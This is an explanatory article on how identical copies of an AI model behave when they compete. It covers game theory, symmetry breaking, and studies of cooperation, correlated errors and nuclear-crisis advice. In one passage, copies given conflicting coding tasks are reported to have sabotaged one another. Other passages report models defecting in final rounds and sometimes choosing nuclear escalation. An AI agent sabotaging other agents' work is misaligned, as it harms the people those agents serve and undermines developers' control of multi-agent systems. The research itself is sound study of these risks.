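# Identical AI agents in competition with each other

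## Identical agents and the games used to study them

An AI agent is a program in which a trained model, today usually a large language model, chooses actions and carries them out, such as sending a message, running a command or making an offer. A developer can run any number of agents on one model, so the same model may decide for both sides when two agents compete. Researchers study whether such rivals act alike, whether they can predict each other's moves, and whether they end up cooperating, colluding, deadlocked or ruined.

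In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic ran a week-long classified market in which AI agents did all the haggling for 69 of its employees, and no human stepped in once trading had begun. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reproduces a negotiation over a broken folding bicycle. The agent for an employee called Celine asked for about $75. The agent for another employee, Rowan, who had told it to talk like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, offered $55. Celine's agent suggested $65, and Rowan's agent accepted. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's leading model, though they represented different people with opposite interests in the price.

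*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) says that identical agents already meet often, partly because everyone wants one of the few most capable models. Agents that share a model can also share its mistakes. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) argues that when one agent makes a bad decision, many others are likely to make it too. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that misaligned behaviour (behaviour at odds with what developers intended) may appear in many instances of a model at once.

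### Degrees of sameness

"Identical" can mean several things, and most experiments do not use the strictest meaning. Kundu and colleagues count two language-model agents as exactly the same only if they share a base model, quantization (the rounding of a model's internal numbers to save memory), surrounding software and prompt. They add that an agent will rarely meet its exact double in practice. Even exact doubles can respond differently to the same text, because a language model normally picks each word at random according to probabilities it has computed. Once two agents start talking, their contexts (everything each has read and written so far) also differ, if only because one of them spoke first.

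In a looser case, the agents have the same trained weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds) but different instructions. The bicycle sale is an example. From here on, "copy" means an agent that runs the same trained model as another, whatever its instructions and context.

Some instructions make two copies of a model behave more differently than others do. In the employee market, Anthropic found that buyers' agents told to bargain hard did not pay significantly less. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from the higher asking prices their owners had set. Changing the model had a larger effect. The same item sold for $3.64 more on average when Opus sold it than when the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did, and with a Haiku seller the bicycle went for $38.

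Other instructions set copies directly against each other. Anthropic had three instances of one model work on the same piece of software and told each to rewrite it in a different programming language, so no two could both succeed. The difference between copies can also be very slight. In *Skill Issue* (2026), one model plays both sides of a two-player game, and only the language of the instructions and observations differs, for example Arabic on one side and German on the other. The design includes 518,400 such matches across eight languages, three models and six games.

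Two agents can also share a design and training data but have different weights. Training starts from random numbers and usually takes the data in a random order, so a developer who runs the same training program twice from different random starts gets two different models. The models may be about equally skilled but have learned different habits where several would work equally well, such as which side to pass on in a corridor. They are not copies in the sense above, and findings about copies may not apply to them.

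The loosest case is agents whose models share a developer or model family. Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are related in this way, but the bicycle's two prices are a reason not to treat them as interchangeable. Models from competing companies can also be similar because their training data overlap, though the degree of similarity has to be measured.

### What "predictable" can mean

Calling copies "predictable" can mean that they choose the same action, that an outsider such as a regulator or a rival firm can forecast what they will do, or that they can forecast each other.

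Behavioural similarity is how often two agents take the same action in the same situation. It does not measure whether they have the same policy (the rule, possibly random, by which an agent turns what it observes into an action) or how predictable their actions are. Suppose two copies each cooperate half the time, independently and at random. They have the same policy, and an outsider who has watched for long enough knows the odds exactly, but the copies take the same action only half the time and neither can predict what the other will do next. In general, two agents that cooperate independently with probability *p* will match with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is only 82% when *p* is 0.9. Conversely, two copies might match every time because they follow a fixed rule, even if the rule is so complicated that nobody can work out its result without running it.

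Kundu and colleagues ran into this ambiguity when they told each language model that it was X% similar to its opponent. Some models interpreted this as a vague likeness of style or values, others as a chance that the two answers were correlated, and others as a chance that both answers came from the same probability distribution. Each interpretation calls for a different decision, so the researchers rewrote the prompt until it clearly referred to how the two agents reason when they face the same strategic problem.

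An agent can try to forecast what a copy of itself will do by asking what it would do in the copy's place, which most outsiders can't do. This helps only if the agent knows that the other is a copy and knows roughly what the other has been told. In the software experiment, neither condition held at the start, because the agents did not know that the others existed. They soon concluded that someone was obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other, although they were all the same model working under similar orders. Anthropic saw this conflict consistently, so an outsider could have forecast it, but the agents misread one another even though they were behaving alike.

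Convergence in training means that agents' strategies settle into a stable pattern as they learn. It describes a process over time, whereas behavioural similarity compares two agents at one moment. For example, two agents that meet every day at a narrow bridge may converge on a pattern in which one always crosses and the other always waits, so their behavioural similarity at the bridge is zero. Agents can also behave alike before their training has converged. A developer can copy a half-trained model and get two agents that act alike today, though next week's version, after more training, will act differently.

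Self-play, which means training or testing an agent against copies of itself, makes the two notions easy to confuse, because both sides run the same model even while its strategy is still changing. Cross-play, which means testing an agent against separately trained or different agents, can give very different results. *SocialGym* (2026) includes Werewolf, a game in which a hidden minority tries to outlast a majority that is hunting for it. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini won 89% of its games as the werewolves against other models, but 37% against itself. The self-play figure is rough because it rests on 30 or 60 games, but chance is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. A model that is good at deceiving others may also be good at detecting deception, and in self-play it faces an opponent with the same skills.

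### Payoffs, dominance and equilibrium

Game theory puts these questions in a form that allows calculation. A game specifies the players, the actions available to each, and each player's payoff for every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that represents how much a player values an outcome, and it need not be money. In the simplest games, two players each choose once, at the same time, without seeing the other's choice.

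The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. A prosecutor holds two suspects separately and offers each a deal for confessing. Staying silent is called "cooperating" (with the other suspect), and confessing is called "defecting". Each entry in the table lists the row player's payoff first.

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

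The four payoffs are usually called the temptation to defect alone (3), the reward for joint cooperation (2), the punishment for joint defection (1) and the sucker's payoff for cooperating alone (0). Any numbers in that order make a Prisoner's Dilemma. Defecting earns 3 instead of 2 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. It is therefore a dominant action, one that does better than the alternative whatever the other player does. Two players who follow this reasoning get 1 each when they could have had 2 each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) notes that a player needs to know only its own payoffs to follow this argument, so on the standard analysis the player doesn't need to predict what its opponent will do.

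Most games have no dominant action, and the standard tool for analyzing them is the equilibrium point, which Nash (1951) defined in *Non-Cooperative Games*. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing alone. For two players with strategies *s* and *t*, this means that *s* earns the first player at least as much against *t* as any other strategy would, and *t* does the same for the second player against *s*. In the prisoner's dilemma, joint defection is an equilibrium because a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0, but joint cooperation is not, because a player who switches alone rises from 2 to 3. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone, and in this one both players earn less than they would if both cooperated.

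A player using a mixed strategy chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities, and the strategy's value is the average payoff that results. If both players in the table above toss fair coins to choose their actions, each of the four outcomes comes up a quarter of the time and each player averages (2 + 0 + 3 + 1) / 4 = 1.5. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed.

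The theory also assumes that each participant acts independently, without communicating or collaborating. This is much less obvious for two agents running on the same model than for two strangers, and a good part of the dispute about copies depends on whether the assumption holds for them.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a symmetric game, meaning that its payoffs depend on the strategies played and not on who plays them. If the two players swap strategies, they also swap payoffs. This symmetry is a property of the game, but it is easy to confuse with the players being identical. Two strangers can play a symmetric game, while Celine's and Rowan's agents were copies playing an asymmetric one, since a seller gains from a high price and a buyer from a low one.

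In a zero-sum game, such as chess or poker, one side's gain is always the other side's loss. Once the two agents had decided to trade, the bicycle's price was zero-sum, since every extra dollar for Celine came from Rowan, but the decision to trade was not, because both could gain from a sale. The Prisoner's Dilemma is not zero-sum either, because the players' combined score can be 4, 3 or 2 points depending on what they do. Copies can benefit from cooperating only in games like these, where the players' interests partly conflict and partly align.

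### Chicken and the Stag Hunt

Chicken takes its name from two drivers who speed toward each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Bertrand Russell compared nuclear brinkmanship to it, and it remains the usual first model of a confrontation that could destroy both sides. Biologists call the same game Hawk-Dove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* presents a version from John Maynard Smith and George Price in which two individuals compete for a resource of fixed value *V*. A Hawk fights for the resource, and a Dove gives way to a Hawk. *C* is the harm to the loser of a fight.

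| Chicken (Hawk-Dove) | Dove | Hawk |
|---|---|---|
| **Dove** | *V*/2, *V*/2 | 0, *V* |
| **Hawk** | *V*, 0 | (*V* − *C*)/2, (*V* − *C*)/2 |

Two Hawks are equally likely to win the prize (*V*) or bear the cost of fighting (*C*), so each gets an average of (*V* − *C*)/2. Two Doves share the prize. The game is Chicken only if *C* is larger than *V*. If *C* were smaller, Hawk would be dominant and the game would be a Prisoner's Dilemma. With *V* = 2 and *C* = 10, two Hawks get −4 each, two Doves get 1 each, and a Hawk facing a Dove gets 2 while the Dove gets 0. Each player's best reply in Chicken is therefore the opposite of the other's choice, which is a problem for two players inclined to choose the same thing.

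The Stag Hunt rewards players for making the same choice. Two hunters choose separately between hunting a stag, which takes both of them, and catching a hare, which either can do alone. The payoffs come from Skyrms's *The Stag Hunt* (2001).

| Stag Hunt | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. Unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who is sure the other will cooperate has no reason to defect, because hunting stag together yields 4 and hunting hare yields 3. A hunter who thinks the other will hunt stag with probability *q* expects 4*q* from hunting stag and 3 from hunting hare, so stag is the better choice only if *q* is above 3/4. A hunter with no idea either way, at *q* = 1/2, hunts hare. A reliable forecast of the other player is therefore very valuable, and a copy might be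 able to make one.

### When the game repeats

All three tables describe a single encounter, but agents in a market may meet many times. If both players know which round of a Prisoner's Dilemma is the last, defecting is dominant in that round. Nothing done in the round before can then affect the last one, so defecting is best there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. But when the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in 1950, the players did not defect in every round. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nash replied that this did not show defection to be irrational in a game played once. He also distinguished games with a fixed end from games that might always go on for another round.

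Repeating a Prisoner's Dilemma with no fixed end changes the players' incentives. Skyrms compares two strategies for a game in which there is always a 60% chance of another round. One always defects. The other, Trigger, cooperates until its partner defects and then never cooperates again. The game lasts 2.5 rounds on average, so with the payoffs used here two Trigger players earn 5 each and two constant defectors earn 2.5 each. When a defector meets a Trigger player, the defector earns 3 in the first round and about 1.5 afterwards, for a total of 4.5, while the Trigger player earns only the 1.5. Trigger is therefore the best reply to Trigger (5 against 4.5), and constant defection is still the best reply to constant defection (2.5 against 1.5). These are the incentives of a Stag Hunt, where cooperation is an equilibrium but is still risky because each player has to guess what the other will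 do.

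## How alike copies of a model act

Two copies of a model that have read the same text have the same policy, or very nearly, because the weights and the text together determine the probability of each possible next word. Their outputs can still diverge, because each copy samples its words independently, and each sampled word becomes part of the text used to predict the next.

Small numerical differences between runs on a company's servers seem to matter little for simple decisions. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) sent 50 requests twice to each of five hosted models that give quick verdicts on which of two answers is better. Four models gave the same verdict both times on every request, and the fifth did so on 96% of them. For one of the four, Jev 1.14, only 36% of the paired outputs matched to the last digit, but a tiny change in a probability flips a verdict only when the two options are almost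 tied.

Agents usually write out some reasoning before they act, so chance has much more influence on what they do. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tested this and found that a model's probability estimates were more alike when it answered repeatedly from the same piece of sampled reasoning than when it reasoned afresh about the same question. Even when two instances had reasoned differently, though, knowing one's answers usually helped somewhat in predicting the other's.

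### Shared probabilities, separate draws

Even when copies of a model sample their answers independently, one copy's answers can help to predict another's if the observer doesn't know how likely the model is to give each answer. If the observer already knows that the model cooperates with probability 0.9 in some game, seeing one copy cooperate doesn't change the probability that the next one will.

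If an observer thinks it equally likely that the model cooperates 90% of the time or 10% of the time, they initially give any copy a 50% chance of cooperating. If one copy cooperates, the observer's probability that the model is the cooperative kind rises to 0.9, and their forecast for a second copy rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. In general, when the observer is unsure about the probability *p* that the model cooperates, seeing one copy cooperate raises the forecast for another from the average of *p* to the average of *p*² divided by the average of *p*. The forecast rises without any communication between the copies, because the first copy's action is evidence about the weights they share.

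Testing one copy of a model shows how likely every copy is to act in a given way. An observer who knows those odds learns nothing more from watching other copies.

### Eighteen agents, one name

Anthropic reports that agents sharing a model and a prompt sometimes made strikingly similar choices. In an early version of an experiment in which agents built a computer game together, 30 agents came online at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in a shared store of code) called "mvp-game-loop", though they could have picked almost any name.

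The chance that two agents drawn at random from the 30 both chose that name is 18/30 × 17/29, or about 35%. Anthropic does not list the other 12 names, so the overall chance that two agents match could be anywhere from 35%, if those names were all different, to 50%, if they were all the same. Always guessing the popular name would have been right 60% of the time, which is remarkable for such an open choice but far from every agent doing the same thing.

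Anthropic also set up a writers' workshop and didn't tell the agents what to write about. Several agents, in several runs, called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When a group of agents had to make something impressive, they could have talked to each other and divided up the possibilities, but more than half built either a ray tracer (a program that draws scenes by following rays of light) or a compiler that could compile its own code. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures.

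Anthropic picked these cases as illustrations and has no human comparison group for them. It expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and will not all run on Claude. Its pricing, queueing and Prisoner's Dilemma runs are better evidence of the downsides of this similarity when agents compete.

### What the rest of the context does

Two agents working for different people rarely receive the same text, and how much this matters depends on what differs. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), the setting described in the text affected the choices of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B far more than the phrasing did. The model chose between pairs of countries on traits such as beauty and democracy, in settings that included news, a school and a video blog. Changing the setting altered the pattern of choices in 31 of 60 comparisons. Rewording the request within a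 setting did so in only 3 of 30, and chance alone would produce one or two.

*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) found that irrelevant text also changes a model's answers to individual test questions, even where the model's overall accuracy hides the changes. Two copies may therefore answer the same question differently because earlier work left different text in their contexts. The questions affected differed from one model to the next. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, the average correlation between models was 0.00, so the questions affected in one model didn't help predict those affected in another.

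### The same crisis, asked five times

A wrong forecast would do the most harm in a military crisis, where models can give different answers even to identical questions. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) asked five models, all now outdated, for advice in their own words. Each model's repeated answers differed far more than a change of wording would explain. They differed less when the question was how to respond to one particular incident, perhaps because there were fewer reasonable options.

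*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models on 151 scenarios written by two experts in international relations. In the 76 escalation scenarios, a nuclear-armed state has to choose between not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force and using nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which state had to decide, and in some versions they added sentences that stressed the danger and raised the possibility of a nuclear strike. Each model answered every prompt five times, giving about 380,000 responses. The table shows the results for the escalation scenarios.

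| Model | All five runs agree | Runs include both nuclear and non-nuclear choices |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3-235B | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
| All models | 43% | 24% |

Requiring all five runs to agree makes the models look more erratic than comparing two copies would. Five runs make ten pairs. All ten pairs match on 43% of the prompts. On another 24%, exactly four runs agree, so six pairs match. On the remaining third, at most four pairs match. Averaged over all the prompts, two runs of the same model give the same answer roughly two times in three.

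That is still low for a choice among five options, especially when one disagreement in the set may be over whether to make a nuclear threat. DeepSeek was the extreme case, with 78% of its nuclear answers coming from prompts where at least one other run had chosen something non-nuclear. Gemini was the steadiest model, but it also chose to use nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

The researchers shuffled the order of the options each time, so the runs were not quite identical. This probably explains little of the disagreement, because the models picked each of the five positions between 16.5% and 22.7% of the time, close to the 20% expected if position had no effect. A more serious limitation is that nobody gave the same questions repeatedly to human experts, so it is unclear whether the models are less consistent than the people they might advise.

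The five runs represent copies advising the same state on the same problem, but copies on opposite sides of a crisis would advise different states. The choice of state made a large difference. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. The added sentences changed no model's rate by more than about 8 percentage points. Some of the gap between states may reflect real doctrine. The researchers read a small sample closely, and a quarter of its answers for China mentioned the country's policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Running a copy on behalf of one state is therefore not enough to predict how another copy will act for its rival.

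Some important decisions are more stable than this. On whether a state should seek nuclear weapons, all five runs agreed on 99% of the prompts, because almost every answer was no. *DelegationBench* (2026), which tests when an agent should ask a person before acting, found that models made the same decision in all five trials on about 80% of scenarios. Copies act most alike when the model clearly favors one option, which is often not the case in a crisis.

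### Habits of play

In a repeated game the other player's moves become part of the context, so small differences can build on each other. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the widest survey of how models play, covering 25 models from seven developers and 38 games, with 51,906 trials and 826,990 decisions. Most games lasted ten rounds, which the prompt stated in advance, and neutral letters stood for the options so that words like "cooperate" would not sway the choice.

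Sixteen of the models, mostly cheap ones, played against each other, themselves and fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. The nine most capable models played only against the fixed strategies, facing each one once in each game.

The models acted much alike in competitive and coordination games. Their coordination rates, for example, were all between 0.62 and 0.85. They differed greatly in the ten games that set private gain against joint gain, four of which were versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano 1.5%.

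Affonso emphasizes this 48-fold gap, but the two models faced different opponents. Opus played only fixed strategies, several of them cooperative, while Nano also played 15 other models and itself. The opponents don't fully explain the gap, though, because right after an opponent had cooperated, Opus cooperated 93% of the time and Nano 2%.

A model's developer is only a limited guide to how often it cooperates. Anthropic's four larger models cooperated between 69% and 72% of the time, but its two small ones did so about 40% of the time. Cooperation fell from 50.3% in OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% in GPT-5 Mini, and rose from 8.3% in Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash. Neither trend reliably predicts the next release, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 35.7%, cooperated much less than Gemini 3 Pro.

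Defection roughly doubled between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini, from about 50% to about 94%. Affonso confuses two rates in warning that a company making this upgrade would get an agent that defects 33 times as often. The actual increase would still be an unpleasant surprise for anyone who had tested only the older model.

A model's average cooperation rate also doesn't show when it defects. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in round nine but never in round ten, the last round, when its opponent could no longer punish it. Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, compared with 10% to 20% for people in similar experiments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had nearly the same overall rate as Opus but dropped to 32% in the last round. Gemini is the easiest of the three to predict in that round because it always defects.

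Affonso compares self-play with cross-play, the most important comparison for copies, only for the sixteen cheaper models. Most of these cooperated with copies of themselves at least as much as with other models, so Affonso treats the self-play rate as a rough ceiling on cooperation in cross-play.

This doesn't require favouritism towards copies, because the prompt described the opponent only as another player. A model that returns cooperation does well against a copy of itself, because both sides keep cooperating, but badly against an opponent that usually defects. GPT-5 Nano gains nothing from playing itself. If two copies each independently cooperate 1.5% of the time, they make the same choice in 97% of rounds, and that choice is nearly always to defect. A developer who tests a cooperative agent only against copies will probably overestimate how well it will do in a mixed market.

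Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, looked for stable styles of play in seven tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Language models from OpenAI and Google played against classic strategies, and one from Anthropic joined them in the last tournament. The researchers varied the chance that a match would end after each round. They described each model's style, or "strategic fingerprint", with four rates: how often it cooperated after both players cooperated, after it was exploited, after it exploited the other player, and after both defected.

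OpenAI's model cooperated more than Google's in every tournament, but how often each cooperated varied with the conditions. When each round had a 10% chance of being the last, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 85% of the time. When that chance was 75%, Gemini's rate fell to 2.2%, while GPT-4o Mini's rose to 95.7%. Under that condition, agents running on Gemini drove those running on GPT-4o Mini out of the tournament. The rates also depended on the opponents. With the chance of ending held at 10%, after being exploited, GPT-4o Mini cooperated 15.5% of the time in a field of mostly classic strategies and 47.3% of the time when most of its rivals were language models. These models are old, and each tournament ran only once.

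Both of these models are also in Affonso's survey, where GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 28.5%. The two studies used different games and opponents, so their figures need not agree, and a model's cooperation rate means little unless the game and opponent are specified. In both studies, though, GPT-4o Mini cooperated more than Gemini 2.5 Flash and was more willing to cooperate after the other side had defected.

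### Models from different companies

If models from rival companies also acted alike, buying from different suppliers would do little to make agents independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines this by comparing models' mistakes, since two good models will agree on many right answers anyway. Across 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on another set, the figures were 42% and 13%.

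Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. This makes it harder to get variety by using several top models at once.

Two models can easily share more errors than random choice would produce, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. People who had never met might well pick the same ones. A high rate of shared error is enough to show that two models are poor checks on each other, but not that they reason in the same way, still less that they would make the same move against an opponent.

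The best-known study of sameness in open-ended writing, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), has a similar problem. The researchers collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests and measured how close the answers were in meaning, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. In 79% of model-request pairs, the average similarity between a model's answers was above 0.8. The average between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote an identical motto for a social media page.

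Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two answers to the same request will look similar because they share a topic, a rough length and a tone. They found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers expressing different ideas had similarity scores above 0.8. Ordinary pairs of answers to the same request passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real sameness remains, but much less than the raw scores suggest.

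Counting how often models give the same idea is easier to interpret. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. Two answers drawn at random would both use a river about 65% of the time. However, people have made this comparison since antiquity, and nobody has a reliable sample of human answers to compare with the models' answers. The researchers collected a small sample but suspected that language models had written most of it. They also found that rewording the request could make the answers less alike. With the most effective wordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify.

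### What these data can predict

The safest prediction about copies of a model is how often they will act in a certain way. Someone who has run a particular version many times in the relevant situation can say roughly how often its copies will cooperate or escalate there. This is useful to a regulator or a company with thousands of agents, because chance largely averages out over many independent runs. With so many runs, however, even rare actions will happen somewhere. If each run has a 2% chance of a disastrous choice, the chance of at least one among 200 independent runs is about 98%.

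A forecast of what one copy will do next is much less reliable, unless the copy's policy is close to a fixed rule, as with Nano's defection and Gemini 3 Pro's last round. Policies in a nuclear crisis usually aren't that close to fixed, and two copies give different answers about a third of the time even when the odds of each answer are known exactly. A copy that tries to predict another copy by working out what it would do itself faces the same limit, because its answer is only one sample from their shared policy and the other copy's action will be a separate sample.

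Forecasts hold up poorly for new versions, new roles and new opponents, though rankings between models seem to hold up better than rates. Evidence from quizzes and metaphors predicts strategic play even less well, because in strategic play a model can respond to what it gains by matching or differing. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) separately measured how alike choices were to begin with and how far they shifted when the payoffs rewarded matching or differing. The language models started out very similar and, like the human players, adjusted to the incentives. They were extremely good at settling on the same action, but worse than people at staying different when the payoffs rewarded it.

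## What game theory predicts when both sides are the same

In the 1951 paper that defined the equilibrium point, Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium that respects all of the game's symmetries. A finite symmetric game therefore always has a symmetric equilibrium, in which every player uses the same strategy, though that strategy may have to be mixed.

The proof uses a rule for revising strategies: each player shifts some probability toward any action that would earn more than their current mix. The rule treats all players alike, so players who start with the same strategy end up with the same revised strategy. The rule is also continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one shared strategy unchanged. If any action earned more than that strategy, the rule would have changed the strategy by shifting probability toward that action, so the strategy is an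 equilibrium.

Copies may be unable to reach some equilibria that strangers can. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026) explains that agents running the same policy on equivalent observations have identical action probabilities. They can act differently only by chance or because one has seen something the other hasn't. The paper cites a 1980 proof by the computer scientist Dana Angluin that identical, anonymous processors can't break symmetry (find a way to act differently) by any fixed rule.

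Both sides can play the same strategy without being in equilibrium, as when both cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If each copy can change its choice independently, as standard theory assumes, the three games introduced earlier have these equilibria.

| Game | Equilibria with different actions | Symmetric equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | None | Both defect (1 each) |
| Stag Hunt | None | Both hunt stag (4 each); both hunt hare (3 each); each hunts stag with probability 3/4 (3 each on average) |
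| Chicken, with *V* = 2 and *C* = 10 | One Hawk and one Dove (2 and 0), either way round | Each plays Hawk with probability 1/5 (0.8 each on average) |

Requiring both players to use the same strategy rules out no equilibria in the Prisoner's Dilemma or the Stag Hunt, because all their equilibria are symmetric. In Chicken, also called Hawk-Dove, it rules out both of the equilibria in which nobody gets hurt. Those two equilibria involve no randomness, and they are available to players who can tell themselves apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Hawk-Dove as having no equilibria without randomness, but this is true only of symmetric equilibria.

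### How often copies fight

In the mixed equilibrium of Hawk-Dove, each player plays Hawk with some probability *p*. Against such a player, Hawk earns (*V* − *C*)/2 with probability *p* and *V* the rest of the time, for an average of *p*(*V* − *C*)/2 + (1 − *p*)*V*. Dove earns nothing against a Hawk and *V*/2 against a Dove, for an average of (1 − *p*)*V*/2. A player will randomize only if these averages are equal, since otherwise it would do better to always play the move with the higher average. Hawk's average exceeds Dove's by (*V* − *pC*)/2, which is zero when *p* = *V*/*C*.

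With *V* = 2 and *C* = 10, each side therefore fights with probability 0.2. If their draws are independent, both fight in 4% of meetings, one fights and the other gives way in 32%, and they share in 64%. Each earns 0.8 on average, while two players who always shared would earn 1 each. But sharing every time isn't an equilibrium, because a player who expected the other to play Dove could play Hawk and get 2.

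When a fight does more damage, both sides play Hawk less often. With *C* = 100, each plays Hawk 2% of the time, both fight in only 0.04% of meetings, and the average payoff rises to 0.98. Each fight does ten times the damage, but fights are a hundred times rarer, so the average loss falls. The chance of at least one fight in 1,000 independent meetings is still 1 − 0.9996¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 33%. The average is a reasonable guide for players who can absorb a loss. If a single fight would destroy both of them, the 33% matters much more, and no finite value of *C* reduces that chance to zero.

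When copies compete by waiting for each other to give up, their losses can also cancel out the value of the prize. *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976) describes a "war of attrition", in which neither side can injure the other, but both lose more the longer they wait, and whoever holds out longer wins a prize worth *V*. No fixed waiting time is stable. In the symmetric solution, each player quits at a random time, with the same chance of quitting at every moment, and is prepared to lose *V* on average. The contest ends as soon as one player quits, by which time each has lost *V*/2 on average. Each wins the prize half the time, so the average net gain is zero.

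### When copies share the dice

The 4% figure depends on separate random draws. Suppose a developer starts two copies with the same seed, the number from which a program generates its apparently random choices. Each copy still plays Hawk 20% of the time, so someone who watched only one of them would notice nothing wrong. But now both play Hawk in 20% of meetings and both play Dove in the other 80%, so the average payoff is 0.2 × (−4) + 0.8 × 1 = 0.

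The average payoff is zero for any *C* above *V*. With *C* = 100, the copies fight in 2% of meetings, 50 times as often as with separate draws, and they are practically certain to fight at least once in 1,000 meetings.

When both copies act on the same random draw, playing Hawk 20% of the time is no longer an equilibrium. A copy that draws Hawk and knows the draw is shared can infer that the other drew Hawk too, so it would do better to give way. But if both copies reason this way and do the opposite of what they drew, they fight in 80% of meetings.

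Network engineers have to guard against the same problem. A computer that joins a local network without an address can pick one of 65,024 at random and check whether another machine is using it. *RFC 3927 IPv4 Link-Local* (Cheshire, 2005) warns that if identical machines start up together and seed their random number generators from the clock, they may all pick the same address, detect the conflict and move "in lock-step" to the same next address, forever. The standard recommends a seed based on something that differs between machines, such as the identifier built into the network hardware.

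Copies of a language model normally sample their words independently, which puts them closer to the 4% case. The risk is greater if a developer fixes the seed or makes the model always choose the most probable next word. Both copies then take the same fixed action instead of playing a mixed strategy, unless their contexts differ.

### Roles that both sides can see

The simplest way to avoid a crash in Chicken is to use a difference that both players can observe. Maynard Smith and Parker considered contests between the discoverer of a resource and a latecomer, where arriving first affects neither the value of the resource nor the odds in a fight. If both follow the rule "fight if you came first, otherwise give way", they never fight. Two copies with this same policy act differently because they observe different roles.

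If both players follow the rule and each comes first half the time, each earns 1 on average with *V* = 2 and *C* = 10. Against rule-followers, a player who ignored the roles and fought 20% of the time would average 1.2 as the discoverer and −0.8 as the latecomer, or 0.2 overall. The opposite rule, under which the latecomer always wins, is just as stable. Neither rule works reliably if the players can disagree about who came first, because two players who both believe they are entitled to the prize will fight.

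Such a rule is also fragile if the same players always lose by it. Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, considered animals that need a territory to breed, where territories last a long time and vacant ones are rare. An animal that always gives way to owners will probably never breed, so it has almost nothing to lose by fighting, and *C* no longer exceeds *V*. Age is a more durable basis for a rule, because a young animal that gives way can expect to benefit from the rule when it is older. Similarly, "agent 1 goes first" might settle disputes between copies if someone reshuffles the numbers often, but the owner of an agent that is always agent 2 would have good reason to tell it to ignore the rule.

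Even a bare label may be enough for identical agents to choose different actions. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 13 language models play single-round games against copies of themselves without communicating. They told each model that its opponent was a copy. They scored the results from −1 for the worst joint outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 for a symmetric equilibrium. In games that reward the players for choosing different actions, several small open models scored below −0.5 because both copies tended to choose the same action, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86.

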